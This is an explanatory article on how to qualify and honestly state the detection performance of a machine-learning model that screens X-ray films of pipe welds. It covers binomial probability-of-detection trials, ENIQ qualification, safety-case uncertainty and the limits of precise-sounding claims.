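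The size matters because an average over all sizes depends on how many pores of each size are in the test. A model that finds 50% of one-millimetre pores, 90% of two-millimetre pores and 99% of four-millimetre pores would score 80% on a test with 100 pores of each size. The same model would score 97% on a test with ten pores of each smaller size and 280 four-millimetre pores. AFGROW warns that adding many very large cracks to a test does not make the estimate more precise.

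A common requirement is a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. To check this for one flaw size, an examiner can give the inspector 29 independent chances to find a flaw of that size. An inspector who detects exactly 90% of such flaws has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of finding all 29, so a perfect result just meets the 95% confidence requirement. The US Air Force prefers to estimate how the probability of detection varies with flaw size, which takes at least 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes but shows how quickly detection gets worse as flaws get smaller.

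ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* adds that an inspector who misses one of the 29 may get 17 more trials, and passes by finding all of those. Finding 45 out of 46 supports a claim of 90% detection with 95% confidence if the examiner planned 46 trials from the start. But when the 17 trials are added only after a miss, an inspector with exactly 90% detection has about a 7% chance of passing in one of the two attempts, so the full procedure gives about 93% confidence.

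The weld companies have adopted the same target for unacceptable defects, which ONR calls the current industry standard. This target is ten times looser than the 1% in the example. If 2% of welds are defective, a model that only just meets the target would wrongly clear 20 of every 10,000 welds. ASTM also requires the 29 flaws to be of the same type and size, so the companies would need at least 87 films to cover pores, wormholes and lack of fusion at one size each.

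A 10% miss rate can be acceptable if the design allows for the missed flaws. NASA's engineers assume that a part leaves inspection with a flaw of the stated size in the worst place, and calculate whether the part will survive. The weld companies would need a comparable argument about how large a defect a pipe can tolerate.

### How ENIQ qualifies a learned inspector

European nuclear operators share a procedure for approving inspections, and they have extended it to machine learning. It comes from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a utility-led group. Under ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the operator first specifies the component, the defects that inspectors must find and the performance they must achieve. An independent panel, called the qualification body, then judges whether the inspection is good enough.

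The panel considers two kinds of evidence. In practical trials, inspectors examine test pieces with deliberate defects. In a technical justification, the applicant collects all other evidence supporting the inspection, such as physical reasoning, laboratory studies and site experience. ENIQ recommends a technical justification in all cases because trials rarely include enough defects for a statistical result, and realistic test pieces can reproduce only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur.

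Physical reasoning lets engineers draw broad conclusions from a few trials. If an ultrasonic signal is strong enough to detect the smallest crack in the worst position, they can usually argue that it will detect larger ones. They cannot extend a neural network's results in this way. In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), ENIQ accepts this and expects the case for a model to depend more on experiments than on physical reasoning. It also suggests that defect types that were rare in training may count as worst cases. A machine-learning inspection system may therefore need more defective samples than a conventional one, and the industry has very few.

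ENIQ recommends that the developers stop training before the qualification and record the model's version. The qualification body keeps its own set of films, which nobody may use for anything else. The set should include both sound and flawed welds, and perhaps some flaws smaller than the target to test the model's margin. One blind trial replaces the usual two trials, in which inspectors know about the defects the first time but not the second.

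ENIQ mentions 100% detection of flaws at or above the target size as one pass mark. How much a pass proves depends on the number of flaws in the test. At 95% confidence, finding all of 10 flaws supports only the claim that the detection rate is at least 74%, while finding all of 300 supports a claim of at least 99%.

ENIQ also distinguishes four roles for a model:

- It independently screens films that a person has already read.
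- It alerts a person who still reads every film in full.
- It replaces part of the person's work.
- It does the whole analysis alone.

All four roles need qualification, even the first, because the model's answers may influence people. The weld model has the third role, so ENIQ would concentrate on whether it finds and locates defects, since nobody checks the areas it clears. But ONR's report is not entirely consistent about the radiographer's job. The radiographer reviews all films with unacceptable defects in one passage, but would "only sample review the AI decisions" in another. The second arrangement would be close to full autonomy, and the companies would have to say which they mean.

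If the inspection passes, the qualification body can issue a certificate. The certificate must list as a limitation any requirement the inspection did not meet, for example that it can detect defects but not measure them. The certificate is evidence for the regulator, not the regulator's approval. *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) describes the outcome as generally a judgement on whether there is high confidence in the inspection, so an assessor who needs a miss rate may have to calculate it from the trial data.

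ENIQ recommends an expiry date for an inspector's certificate, but a certificate for equipment can last indefinitely if nothing changes. A model that does an inspector's job would presumably still get an equipment certificate. This makes sense for the model's weights, which stay fixed, but the films it reads can change gradually without anyone deciding to change them.

### The repaired statement

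The companies therefore need to list the events that would void the result. Some are obvious, such as retraining the model or replacing the film scanner. ENIQ suggests monitoring false alarms to detect less obvious events, because sound welds are much more common than defective ones. Suppose the plant inspects 1,000 welds a month, 20 of them defective. If the false-alarm rate rises from 3% to 6%, the radiographer will see about 59 false alarms in the first month instead of 29. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 2%, the model will miss one extra defect every five months, which probably nobody will notice.

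A sudden drop in false alarms can be as worrying as a rise. If the scanner goes slightly out of focus, everything on the film looks fainter, and the model may raise fewer false alarms while missing more defects. The companies should set a lower limit on false alarms as well as an upper one.

With all of its parts, the claim that began as "99% accurate" might read:

> Version 3.2 of the model, with its alarm threshold at 0.30, read digitised X-ray films of stainless-steel pipe welds with walls 10 to 20 millimetres thick. It flagged all 300 films that showed an unacceptable pore, wormhole or lack of fusion at least 3 millimetres long. An independent body chose these films, each from a different weld that the developers had never used, and confirmed the defects by cutting open the welds. For films like these, the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The model also flagged 30 of 1,000 films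 of sound welds. A radiographer must read every flagged film and a random 5% of the rest. The result does not cover cracks, repaired welds, smaller defects, or defects that radiographers did not see on the film. It no longer applies if anyone changes the model, the threshold, the scanner, the X-ray procedure or the welding process, or if the model flags fewer than 1.5% or more than 4.5% of sound welds in a month.

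This version is much longer than the original, but an inspector can check every part of it. Operators of a plant with thicker pipes can also see at once that they need their own test. ONR likewise expects companies to validate a model again before transferring it to a new use, although what they learned the first time may speed up the work.

### Recording doubt in the safety case

In the safety case, the repaired statement supports a claim about welds, which supports a claim about leaks, and each step can fail. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method that Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 for keeping track of the doubts. Engineers leave the main argument as it is and attach a separate note on confidence to each step, whether they are relying on a piece of evidence, assuming something about the context, or inferring one claim from another.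 Each note gives the reasons for believing the step, the doubts that remain, and why those doubts are small enough to accept.

| Step | Kind | A doubt to record | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flagged all 300 defective films | Evidence | The developers may have seen some of the films | An independent body holds the films |
| Films from the plant resemble the test films | Context | A new welder may cause unfamiliar defects | Full human reading for the first months |
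| A low miss rate means that few defective welds enter service | Inference | The radiographer may dismiss correct alarms | A trial of the model and radiographers together |
| Few defective welds mean an acceptable risk of leaks | Inference | The missed defects may be the most dangerous ones | Pressure tests and later inspections by another method |

The third row could matter more than the model's errors. In the example, about 294 sound welds and 200 defective ones out of 10,000 raise an alarm, so most alarms are false. If the radiographer wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct alarms, 10 defective welds in 10,000 enter service this way, five times as many as the model might miss.

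Some researchers have tried to combine the doubts into one confidence score for the whole argument. If an engineer is 95% confident in each of five independent steps, the combined confidence is about 77%. The *Addressing uncertainty* paper notes that such scores depend on subjective judgements. The weld test's 95% was calculated, but a 95% for "the plant's films resemble the test films" would be someone's opinion. Multiplying them hides this difference, so a written list of doubts is probably more useful to an inspector.

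The operator can also decide not to rely on the miss rate. Operations Engineer reports that participants in ONR's earlier trial recommended this where a failure would have significant consequences. They would set the AI's probability of failure to 1 until there are better ways to assess its uncertainty. For the welds, this means assuming that all 200 defective welds in 10,000 enter service, then showing that the other protections are sufficient. If they are, the exact miss rate affects the cost of repairs but not the safety claim.

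### "No failure was found" and "failure is rare"

A test result of "no failure was found" is not enough to predict that failure will be rare in service, because the test may have been unable to reveal a failure. The weld companies, for example, could truthfully report no false alarms in testing because the test contained no normal films.

Only a sample that resembles the films the model will see in service can support a failure rate. If testers deliberately look for difficult films and the model handles all of them, the result is encouraging but doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary films. If they find five failures this way, the result shows which defects to fix or exclude, but not that failures are common. A good report therefore presents the two kinds of test separately.

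Claims that an AI system is unable to do something dangerous can go further than the test results support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a safety-case claim. Tests in which the model did not do X show only that it did not do X in those attempts, with those instructions and tools.

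### Whether precise wording misleads

A critic could object that this precision makes weak evidence look strong. A sentence with a version number, a sample size and a 95% bound sounds scientific even if half the films were near-copies. Managers may remember the 1% figure without the conditions attached to it.

NASA publishes standard flaw sizes that most qualified inspectors should be able to find with 90% probability and 95% confidence, so individual inspectors do not have to prove that they can. The idea dates from the Space Shuttle programme in the early 1970s. According to NASA statistician Peter Parker, most of the agency's spaceflight designs rely on these sizes.

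Prosser (2023) reported several problems from a reanalysis of the original data. The original researchers used the same set of flaws for every inspection method, although it did not suit all of them. They etched the cracks with chemicals, which only one method required and which may have made radiography look better than it was. They included no specimens without flaws, so nobody could estimate the false alarms. Some of the published sizes came from engineering judgement or uncited studies.

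Vague wording would have been worse, because nobody could have tested a claim that radiography "reliably finds small cracks". NASA could compare an exact size, probability and confidence with the data. This only partly answers the objection, because the comparison came about 50 years later, after engineers had designed many spacecraft around the numbers. A bound is safer to use if it always appears with the origin of its data, as in the repaired statement.

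Operators should also leave out any number they cannot support. If the weld companies did not know whether their 300 films were independent, they could still report that the model missed none of them, but they should not add the 1%. Until they test the model on normal films, they should list false alarms as "not measured".
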